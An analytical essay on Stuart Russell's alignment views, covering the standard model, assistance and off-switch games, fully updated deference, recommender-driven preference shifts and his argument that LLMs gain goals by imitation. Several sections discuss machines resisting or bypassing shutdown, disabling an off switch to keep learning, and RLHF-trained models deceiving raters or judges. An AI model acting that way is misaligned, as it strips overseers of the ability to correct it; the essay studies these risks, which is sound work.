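# Stuart Russell's 2019 AI Alignment Podcast interview, compared with his later views on alignment and large language models

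## What did Russell claim in the 2019 interview?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He co-founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, according to the guest notes to Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. His book *Human Compatible*, which argues that the usual way of building AI will become dangerous as machines grow more capable, came out on 8 October 2019. On the same day, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released an episode of its *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) in which the host, Lucas Perry, talked with Russell for a little over an hour. "AI alignment" is the problem of getting AI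 systems to do what people want.

Russell told Perry that the worry went back to the first edition of the textbook, in 1994, which had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. In the interview, he called that section "a little equivocal". He decided only around 2013 that he and his colleagues had been thinking about AI the wrong way altogether.

By October 2019, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had become the dominant approach to image and speech recognition, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol three years before. AI was less advanced at language. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, in February, and did not release the full model until November. No chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out three years later, was in mass use.

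Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, never come up in the interview, though Russell mentions some related topics. He counts machine translation among deep learning's successes, and he recalls the Unix Consultant, a program by his late colleague Bob Wilensky that answered computer users' questions in ordinary English. He also says that everything people have ever written down is evidence about their preferences, which implies that a machine might learn from text what people want. Neither Russell nor the interviewer suggests that learning to predict text might itself produce a broadly capable system.

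Russell does not say when he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. Perry mentions a range of "50 to a hundred years" when he summarizes other researchers' forecasts in a question about how long regulation would be needed. Russell responds by discussing human autonomy and does not comment on the range. Elsewhere, he says of AGI, "if and when it happens".

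### The standard model

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model. In this model, people write down an objective as a reward function, a cost function or a logical goal, and the machine picks whatever actions best achieve it.

Russell says that if a passenger tells a self-driving car of this sort to go to the airport, getting there becomes the car's "sole life purpose". But the passenger has other goals, and would no longer want to go if the hospital called to say their child was in the emergency room, or if a traffic jam had already made them miss the last flight. Similarly, when someone asks another person to fetch a coffee, both understand without saying so that murder, emptying a bank account or walking 300 miles across the desert would be too much.

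The machine chooses the action *a* that maximises the expected value of *R*, the objective people gave it. What the person cares about, *U*, covers far more than *R* does. If *U* includes something that *R* leaves out, the machine will give up any amount of that thing for the smallest gain in *R*. An engineer can add missing terms to *R*, such as a penalty for spending money, and real systems have many such terms. But Russell called building in the right objective "fundamentally impossible", because people do not fully know their own preferences and so can never complete the list. He had never tried durian, for example, and could not say whether he would love it or find it disgusting.

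Russell would rather have the machine treat each request as expressing a small part of a much larger set of preferences. The machine knows these preferences only in part and learns about them from people's behaviour. People already treat each other's requests this way. If someone asks for coffee and the desert petrol station has none, a sensible companion offers tea.

When a weak machine has the wrong objective, people can reset it, fix the objective and try again. Russell argued that this stops working once machines are more intelligent than people. A machine cannot achieve its objective while it is off, so a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, and a sufficiently intelligent one may succeed. Humanity would then be in "a kind of a chess match" with a machine whose aims conflict with human aims, "and we wouldn't win". The argument assumes that the machine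 is more intelligent than people, which in 2019 was a supposition about the future, and that it pursues its one objective to the exclusion of everything else, which Russell took to be a fair description of the algorithms of the time.

Russell thinks the mistake is much older than AI. Economics maximises utility, profit or welfare. Control theory minimises a cost function that measures how far a system strays from ideal behaviour, operations research maximises a sum of rewards, and statistics minimises an expected loss. In each case, the procedure takes as given a quantity that someone outside it supplies. "All of these disciplines have the same bug," he says. The closest he comes to finding an exception is the economists' principal-agent problem, in which an employer has to get useful work out of an employee who would rather be at home watching football. But the employer in that problem is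 not less intelligent than the employee, and Russell can think of no existing case in which the party supposedly in control is the less intelligent one.

Russell says general-purpose AI would be, roughly speaking, "the biggest event in human history". He argues that hospitals and railways are expensive because every stage of making them takes human time. If machines did all the work, he thinks everyone on earth could live about as well as someone at the 90th percentile in the United States, which would mean a tenfold rise in world GDP. If nobody solves the control problem, people must either hold AI back, which he thinks would be very hard, or lose control of it. Solving it would still leave the problems of misuse and the slow loss of human skills, which he calls enfeeblement.

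### Why narrow tools are no refuge

Perry raised the possibility of avoiding the problem by building only narrow systems, each for a single job, an approach usually called "tool AI". Russell gave two reasons for doubting it.

His first reason comes from the history of handwriting recognition. Programmers could have written special-purpose tests for the letter S (a curvy line, three bends, no loops), but instead they trained systems on labelled images. Yann LeCun, then at AT&T, wanted to read the words and figures on checks, and by Russell's account he invented convolutional neural networks to do it. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, and they turned out to be useful for much more than checks. Russell simplifies the history by treating convolutional networks and deep learning as the same thing. Convolutional networks are one family within deep learning,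 and by 2019 machine translation ran mostly on other designs. Still, a very narrow project did yield a very general technique. This is evidence against the hope that narrow projects will keep the field narrow, but it does not show that a narrow product, such as a check reader, is dangerous.

Russell's other argument is that a tool can be an agent, that is, a system that perceives the world and acts on it. A Go program is an agent in a very small world, because it perceives the board and chooses a move. A defender of tool AI could answer that the small world is what makes the program safe, since it can do nothing except place stones. But Russell also gives the example of a robot that keeps the house clean and looks after the dog, which has to be an agent too and works in the same world as people do. If engineers improve its perception and planning, he says, "we're effectively going to be creating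 general purpose intelligent agents". This is a reasonable forecast of what engineers will choose to build, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't stop before reaching general-purpose agents.

### Social media as the first failure

Russell gave social media as an example of the standard model already doing serious harm. Platforms earn money from clicks, so their algorithms select posts to maximise clicks. Russell said the algorithms ended up changing users, which was more profitable than showing them what they already liked. In his account, the algorithms show someone material to one side of their current tastes and gradually move them towards an extreme, where they become "a more predictable clicker". He was tentative about the mechanism, saying the algorithms "seem to have figured out" how to do this, but he called the result a "catastrophe" without hedging. He cited no study in the interview.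 In the book, he also listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

In a blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Freitas-Groff argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from making them more predictable would probably be obscured by noise and by the much larger gain from showing them what they already wanted. Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing people's behavior from changing their preferences, which Russell had conflated. Introducing someone to a channel they had never heard of changes what they click on, but not necessarily what they want.

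Russell's later research is more careful than the interview. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, attributes the incentive to change users' preferences to planning ahead. A "myopic" recommender serves the user's current desires and has no incentive to change them, but one that learns to maximise engagement over a long period does, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. According to the paper, recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but long-horizon training is a growing trend.

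The team then simulated users whose tastes drift with what they see, and calculated how much of a recommender's engagement would have been lost if those tastes had instead drifted as they would under random recommendations. By that measure, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting tastes. Because the simulated users were designed to have shifting tastes, this shows that the incentive is real but not how far real people's tastes move. The team wrote that how much undesirable influence occurs in practice "has yet to be measured", whereas Russell had told Perry three years earlier that it had already happened.

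Field experiments since then have mostly measured political attitudes, but they leave little doubt that feed algorithms change what people *see*. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, gave about 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India randomly chosen posts for a month, while 6 million kept the usual feed. Views of toxic posts, mainly attacks on minorities, fell by 27%, and time on the platform fell by 35%. The algorithm had been giving people more of what they already preferred, so random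 posts reduced toxic views by 49% among those who had seen the most toxic material beforehand and raised them from about 10 to 13 a month among those who had seen the least.

People's preferences hardly changed. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization on issues or affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They found no effect on any of eight attitude measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In Kalra's survey, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable. Kalra's users also became 18% more likely to share a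 toxic post when they saw one, which suggests that they kept their taste for posts the feed had stopped showing them.

That counts against Russell's claim, but less than it seems, because these experiments mostly took people off a feed. If a feed has shaped someone's tastes over years, one to three months without it may not reverse the change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm off changed no political attitudes. Switching it on, for people who had been using the chronological feed, moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and led people to follow more conservative activists. People who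 switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed.

This is the best evidence on Russell's side. A commercial feed changed people's opinions and choices, and the effect persisted in the accounts they followed. People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may differ from other users, so the asymmetry is uncertain. The results also don't match the mechanism Russell described, in which a feed that makes users' clicks more predictable should push left-leaning users left and right-leaning users right. On X, the movement was in one direction, Democrats barely moved, and neither partisanship nor affective polarization changed.

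Researchers can deliberately shift affective polarization by reranking social media feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a project led from the Berkeley center that Russell co-founded, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 users. Together, the algorithms narrowed the gap in feeling between the parties by about 1.5 points in 100. That is small, though the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes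 a day, which fits poorly with the idea that the extremes are where platforms make money.

So feeds greatly change what people see and can slightly shift their opinions. None of these experiments was designed to measure whether people's clicks became easier to predict. That was Russell's central claim, and he stated it as fact, but it remains a hypothesis.

### The claims, by type

A forecast either comes true or fails. A conditional claim can be fully tested only when its condition is met, and a proposal must be judged by how well it works. Russell's claim about social media was instead about the world in 2019.

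1. If machines become more intelligent than people and pursue a fixed objective that people got wrong, people will lose control of them. (Conditional)
2. Nobody will manage to build the right objective into a machine. (Forecast)
3. AI researchers should abandon the standard model and build machines that are uncertain about what people want. (Proposal)
4. If a machine is uncertain in this way, it will ask permission and let people switch it off. (Conditional)
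5. Work on narrow tools will end in general-purpose agents. (Forecast, with no date)
6. Click-maximising algorithms have changed users' preferences to make them more predictable. (Claim about 2019)
7. If people keep control of general-purpose AI, it could raise world output about tenfold, though misuse and enfeeblement would remain. (Conditional)
8. A halt to AI development is not plausible, unless bigger catastrophes change people's minds. (Forecast)
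9. Governments should begin with common-sense rules, such as a ban on AI systems that pass themselves off as human. (Proposal)

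## How does an assistance game work, and what have tests of it shown?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell loosely described his alternative to the standard model as a "coupled system" of a machine and someone who wants it to do something good for them. The assistance game is the mathematical version. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at the start only the human knows what the reward depends on.

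Alan Fern and colleagues published an early version in 2014, in which the human was part of the machine's environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a second player, who can choose actions in order to teach the machine. Russell was one of the authors. Their game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, *s*
- a set of actions for the human, *a*ᴴ, and another for the machine, *a*ᴿ
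- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters, *θ*, each standing for something the human might want
- a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which both players receive at every step
- the probability of each starting state and *θ*, which both players know
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

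The human sees *θ* and the machine does not. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that maximises the expected return the players share:

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The machine starts with a probability for each *θ* and revises it whenever the human does something.

In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. But a machine that took this to mean the human mainly wanted staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 but shows the machine that the two are nearly equal in value. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers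 what people want from how they behave, doesn't allow for this kind of signaling because it assumes that people behave as if the machine weren't there.

The game has only one human, and even this case has plenty of complications, although Russell told Perry that it was "relatively straightforward to solve" and that the complications come in when a machine acts for many people.

### The off-switch game

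Russell's claim that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off rests on a very small assistance game. In the version in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine has three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing human oversight. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

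Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the machine waits, a perfectly rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. So the machine gains by leaving the switch alone. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below one third.

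| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | about 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the machine believes, it never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information. If the human makes mistakes, the machine's incentive to wait grows with its own uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. People would sometimes want a machine not to wait for an unreliable human. In the paper's example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Engineers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible,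 because a machine with no information about what people want is useless to them.

The model also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows, which is odd for a theory about machines more intelligent than people. Russell later helped to drop this assumption. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), while new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). Matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

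If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, at 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even when the user is perfectly rational, the machine can benefit the user by bypassing the off switch. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer to a rational human who has all of its information. When the human has only some of that information, though, giving them more can make the machine defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. Giving people better information is therefore not a reliable way to keep the off switch working.

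### Fully updated deference

Waiting for the decision of a human who never errs is worth 4 more than acting when the chance of harm is 20%, but only 0.2 more when the chance is 1%. In the second case, a human who errs one time in fifty wipes out the gain. Since the machine is supposed to learn what people want, its uncertainty should keep shrinking, and so should its reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have raised this objection to Russell's proposal, calling it the problem of "fully updated deference". They add that a machine can predict this, so it may do better to avoid shutdown today, finish learning what people want, and then act on it.

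Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2016. In their model, the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. They noted that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

If the machine has learned correctly what people want, it overrides them only when they are about to make a mistake by their own standards, so there is little to object to. The danger is a machine that has learned the wrong thing and that people can no longer correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers.

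Russell argued that the machine will announce its action and wait unless it is certain what the human will decide. If the action is just to keep observing, and that is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?" His argument assumes a perfectly rational human. His own paper shows that when the human can err, a machine can prefer to act while still uncertain.

He also said that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true one a starting probability of zero. Yudkowsky replied that the machine doesn't need to be certain, because it stops learning once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and by then its best estimate may be far from what people want.

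A small result in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) supports Yudkowsky here. The paper studies a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so it treats a side block as certain under A and as having a probability of one half under B. If the person then places a side block, a robot that gave A a probability of *b* now gives it 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot goes on to build B even if the person wants A, and nothing the person does with the blocks can stop it. The robot fails in this way even though it gave the true goal a nonzero starting probability, of up to 33%. The failure lasts for one short task, so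 it doesn't show that a machine with years to learn would stay wrong.

The solution in this case is a robot that expects people to teach it. It reasons that a person who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in games where people can single out each goal by an action. But the robot can misread people who aren't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that takes people literally does better with a person who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a person who doesn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that their robot may be more sensitive to mistakes about whether people are teaching, but argue that it is also easier to steer.

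Russell's last reply was that small errors don't matter. If the machine maximises a slightly wrong objective, and people still get 99.9% of what the right one would have given them, that is "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". This is true, but Russell assumes that a slightly wrong objective leads to only a slightly worse outcome. Yudkowsky worries that maximising an objective that looks nearly right can be disastrous.

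So a machine's uncertainty about what people want lets them correct it for a time, but doesn't give them a permanent off switch. Whether they will still need one after that depends on how well the machine can learn their preferences.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Russell told Perry that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude from Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo that he had wanted to lose. People are also short-sighted, weak-willed and emotional, and their earlier commitments shape what they do. Russell, for example, kept talking instead of trading stocks on his phone because he had agreed to do the podcast. A machine has to allow for all of this before it can infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

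Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that it is impossible to work out what someone wants from their behaviour alone. What someone does depends on both what they want and how they go about getting it, and for any set of preferences, some way of choosing would have produced the same behaviour. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of what they seem to want.

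When Perry raised the result, Russell answered with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is logically possible, he said, that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so bad at losing that he kept finding the best moves. But Russell said it makes no sense to attribute a goal to someone who always passes up the obvious way to achieve it. He proposed assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine can then infer that someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and work from easy cases like this to harder ones.

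The theorem shows that a machine needs some assumption about how people choose, and Russell supplies one, so his answer does not refute it. He more or less agreed, calling the difference one of emphasis. His assumption works well for coal and money, but it is much less useful for working out whether someone really wants the cigarette they are lighting, or what they would want from a world that no one has yet seen. Somebody also has to tell the machine which choices count as obvious.

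The post in Astral Codex Ten similarly complained that designers who cannot write down human preferences must now write down the rules for inferring them. Russell replied that by that standard computer science had never made any progress. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, he said, but people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove it correct. His reply is a fair defence of learning over hand-coding, but mathematicians can prove a square-root algorithm correct because they agree on what a square root is.

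### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, tested an assistance game in the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, in a space 11 blocks by 10 by 10. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose one for each mistake.

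With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the human will do next. The program then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.

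The team first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human, trained to imitate recordings of five people. On its own, the simulated human took 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, it took 158 and the pair finished 80%; the assistant built 27% of the house. Sixteen real players then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

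The experiment also bears on the argument about rationality. Simulated humans that chose nearly optimal moves predicted real people's moves poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best simulated humans combined imitation with planning. The team needed some assumption about how people fall short of optimal choices, and in this experiment they could get it from data.

Laidlaw and colleagues present their method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters can mistake a bad answer for a good one, so RLHF can reward deception. It also usually scores one reply at a time, which gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user wants rather than what the user approves of. The team did not test RLHF in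 Minecraft, because it is hard to rate a single move such as a step to the left. The results therefore show an advantage only over imitation. They also don't cover shutdown or cases where the true goal is unlike anything in training.

For language models, the team proposes treating each chat message as an action and a written task description, taken from a large collection, as the hidden goal. One language model plays the user, who knows the task, and another judges at the end of the conversation whether the assistant has completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. An assistant trained this way would gain by asking questions and gain less by fooling the user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. The judge's verdict is a fixed objective that people supply, so training this way brings back part of the standard model.

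In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studied a human and an assistant who must work out a common code over many rounds of play. They gave the first efficient algorithms guaranteeing that, in the long run, the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which real people won't do. It also assumes that the human's preferences, though they may change from round to round, don't change in response to the assistant's actions. Russell said that kind of influence on preferences was what had gone wrong with social media.

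### When should an assistant ask?

Asking the user a question is a mild form of deference, so the off-switch calculation also applies to it. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, waiting for a perfect human gains 4, so a machine should interrupt only if doing so reduces the human's payoff by less than 4. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into assistants based on large language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve its actions, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

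In a test of planning household tasks to suit someone's tastes, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six points. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking first wasn't worthwhile. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. The users were played by language models, so real people may be less patient or less clear.

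This is probably the most practical form of Russell's idea so far. It does not change the language model's training but puts the uncertainty in a separate procedure built around the model. It can therefore make an assistant more considerate without showing that the model itself defers to people.

### What if there is no utility function to learn?

Every version of the game so far assumes that the human has a definite *θ*. In Russell's durian example, a person doesn't know their own preferences, which still suggests that there is something to know. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies that a definite *θ* exists, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks them. If Berlin is right, no such ranking can fully describe what people value, and an assistance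 game that estimates one is estimating something that doesn't exist.

In response, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replaced the fixed *θ* with a list of goals in plain language, which the assistant revises during the conversation. They tested this on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. The method can handle people who make up their minds as they talk, but not values that can't be ranked.

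Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considered the harder case, in which a person cannot compare two options, and found that it matters for safety. Someone who has to choose between them may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes a complete ranking will treat this as error. In the off-switch example, a machine that overestimates *e* in this way may stop deferring to someone who has made no mistake. The three conclude that the machine must be able to represent "neither is better". Spizzirri replies to proposals of this kind that the machine must still act, and that unless it goes back to the human every time, it will either weigh the values against each other after all or choose arbitrarily.

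Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. That would also deal with fully updated deference, since a machine that had finished learning would still have to obey. But it gives up the most attractive part of Russell's idea, which was that obedience would follow from the machine's uncertainty about what people want, so nobody would need to add it as a rule.

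## Does the 2019 argument apply to large language models?

Russell told Perry that everything people have written is evidence about their preferences. He was describing inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine would use that evidence to help people get what they want. Large language models (LLMs) learn from much the same writing, but developers train them to continue it. If many people write that they want coffee in the morning, inverse reinforcement learning should produce a machine that makes them coffee, whereas an LLM learns to write "I want coffee".

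The first and longest stage of training adjusts the model's parameters, *w*, to minimise

−E[log *p*ᵥᵥ(next word | preceding words)]

This expected loss is small when the model gives high probability to the words people wrote, but the formula doesn't include their reasons for writing them. In 2019, Russell listed expected loss among the quantities with "the same bug". But a finished LLM doesn't act in the world to make text more predictable, so Russell needed a different account of what could go wrong.

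### The imitation argument

He gave the most compact version in July 2024, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024):

1. LLMs do not optimise a fixed objective. Developers train them to imitate human behaviour.
2. Human behaviour comes from people pursuing goals.
3. By Occam's razor, a system that learns to imitate behaviour will probably contain something like whatever produced it. So LLMs will have goals, and these will be human goals.
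4. LLMs will pursue those goals for themselves instead of helping people to achieve them.

Trying to persuade someone to marry you, he said, is "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal".

The argument dates from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. That March, Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus appeared on Sam Harris's podcast, in *The Trouble with AI* (2023), where the topics included "emergent goals". Russell made most of the argument in his April talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023). He considered whether imitating people might make a machine want what they want "almost coincidentally", and answered that it depends on the type of goal. With what he called common goals, such as mitigating climate change, everyone is happy whoever does the work. Indexical goals depend on who has them. If Russell wants to drink coffee, a robot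 that drinks the coffee hasn't helped him. Becoming ruler of the universe is also an indexical goal. Russell concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment" because people have many indexical goals.

His fullest account is in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July. He explained that higher-level goals, such as winning office or keeping a job as a journalist, guide a writer's choice of each word. An LLM may learn each goal as a "mode" of writing, much as a multilingual model learns a mode for each language. When something in the conversation activates a mode, the LLM tends to choose words that achieve the goal.

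Russell became more certain over time that LLMs have internal goals. In May 2023, he said, "We don't know if they have their own internal goals," according to CNN (2023). In July, he told the senators that LLMs "may be forming their own objectives". A year later, he said "you're going to get goals inside the large language models", but he gave the same example as in 2023, a marriage proposal.

### Does imitation produce goals?

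Most of the argument rests on Occam's razor. To predict text by millions of people, a model has to infer from the opening of a document what sort of person is writing and what they want. This requires it to represent people's goals but not to have them, just as a novelist can write a convincing marriage proposal without wanting to marry anyone. An LLM might learn about goals as facts about writers, which would be close to what Russell hoped for in 2019.

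Armstrong and Mindermann proved that what someone wants cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, which is also a problem for Russell's argument when it is applied to LLMs. His answer for people was to assume that they are minimally rational. Nobody has shown that a similar assumption is safe for a neural network, so even if an LLM writes like someone with a goal, that doesn't establish which goal it has, or whether it has one.

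The difference between representing a goal and having one matters less when the model can act. An LLM that plays a jealous lover and can send emails may do the same damage as a jealous lover for as long as the role lasts. Russell's talk of modes requires only temporary roles like this, but they fit poorly with the danger he described in 2019, a "chess match" that needed an opponent with one lasting objective. In the testimony, he said that an LLM's goals need not be consistent, so it might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A collection of roles that change with the conversation is a weaker opponent, though it could still influence a great many people, as in Russell's example of chatbots gradually making the public more hostile to China.

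His main evidence was a conversation in February 2023 between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose and told him to leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him advice and then went back to the subject of love. Russell said on a World Economic Forum podcast that year that other explanations were possible, but that the "natural explanation" was that something in the conversation had activated a goal.

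Another fairly natural explanation is that the conversation was by then full of declarations of love, and a system trained to continue text tends to produce more of the same. The messages Russell quoted to the Senate repeat themselves almost word for word, whereas someone trying to win Roose over would probably have changed tactics. Returning to the subject after an interruption is better evidence of a goal, but one conversation can't settle the question.

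The last step, that LLMs will pursue human goals for themselves, also depends on those goals lasting through the rest of training. In the training Russell described to the Senate, paid workers write conversations in which one of them plays a machine that answers questions politely and helpfully, and the LLM learns to imitate these conversations too. The goal behind that behaviour is to help someone else, which is what Russell wants machines to do. Next comes RLHF, which Russell compared to saying "Bad Dog" and hoping that the dog starts to behave. He is right that RLHF guarantees nothing, and he told the Senate that it makes bad answers less frequent without eliminating them. But the 2024 version of the argument leaves out this later training. It gives a reason why an LLM might start with self-serving goals but doesn't explain why the LLM would still have them afterwards.

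### The fixed objective comes back

In 2024, Russell added imitation to his older diagnosis, which he calls the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, then found that this included his food and his family. Similarly, people give a machine an objective that differs from what they really want, and the machine achieves exactly that objective. "In recent years, it's gotten worse," Russell said, because LLMs pick up objectives by imitation that nobody chose and that also differ from what people want.

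The imitation argument extends Russell's 2019 account of the problem, but his proposed solution applies less well to LLMs. Russell said that machines uncertain about their objective would avoid "at least the first problem", meaning objectives that people specify wrongly. An assistance game assumes that engineers can make a machine optimize for the human's reward. If imitation has already given an LLM goals of its own, engineers would first have to remove or override them.

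His claim that LLMs do not optimise a fixed objective was also only partly true by 2024. As he had told the Senate, RLHF learns a "quality metric" for answers and uses it to improve the model. That metric is an objective, even though it is learned from people's ratings rather than written by hand. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that results in mid-2023 first convinced the company that it could scale up the training of "reasoning models". These begin as ordinary pretrained LLMs and learn to work through problems in long chains of thought.

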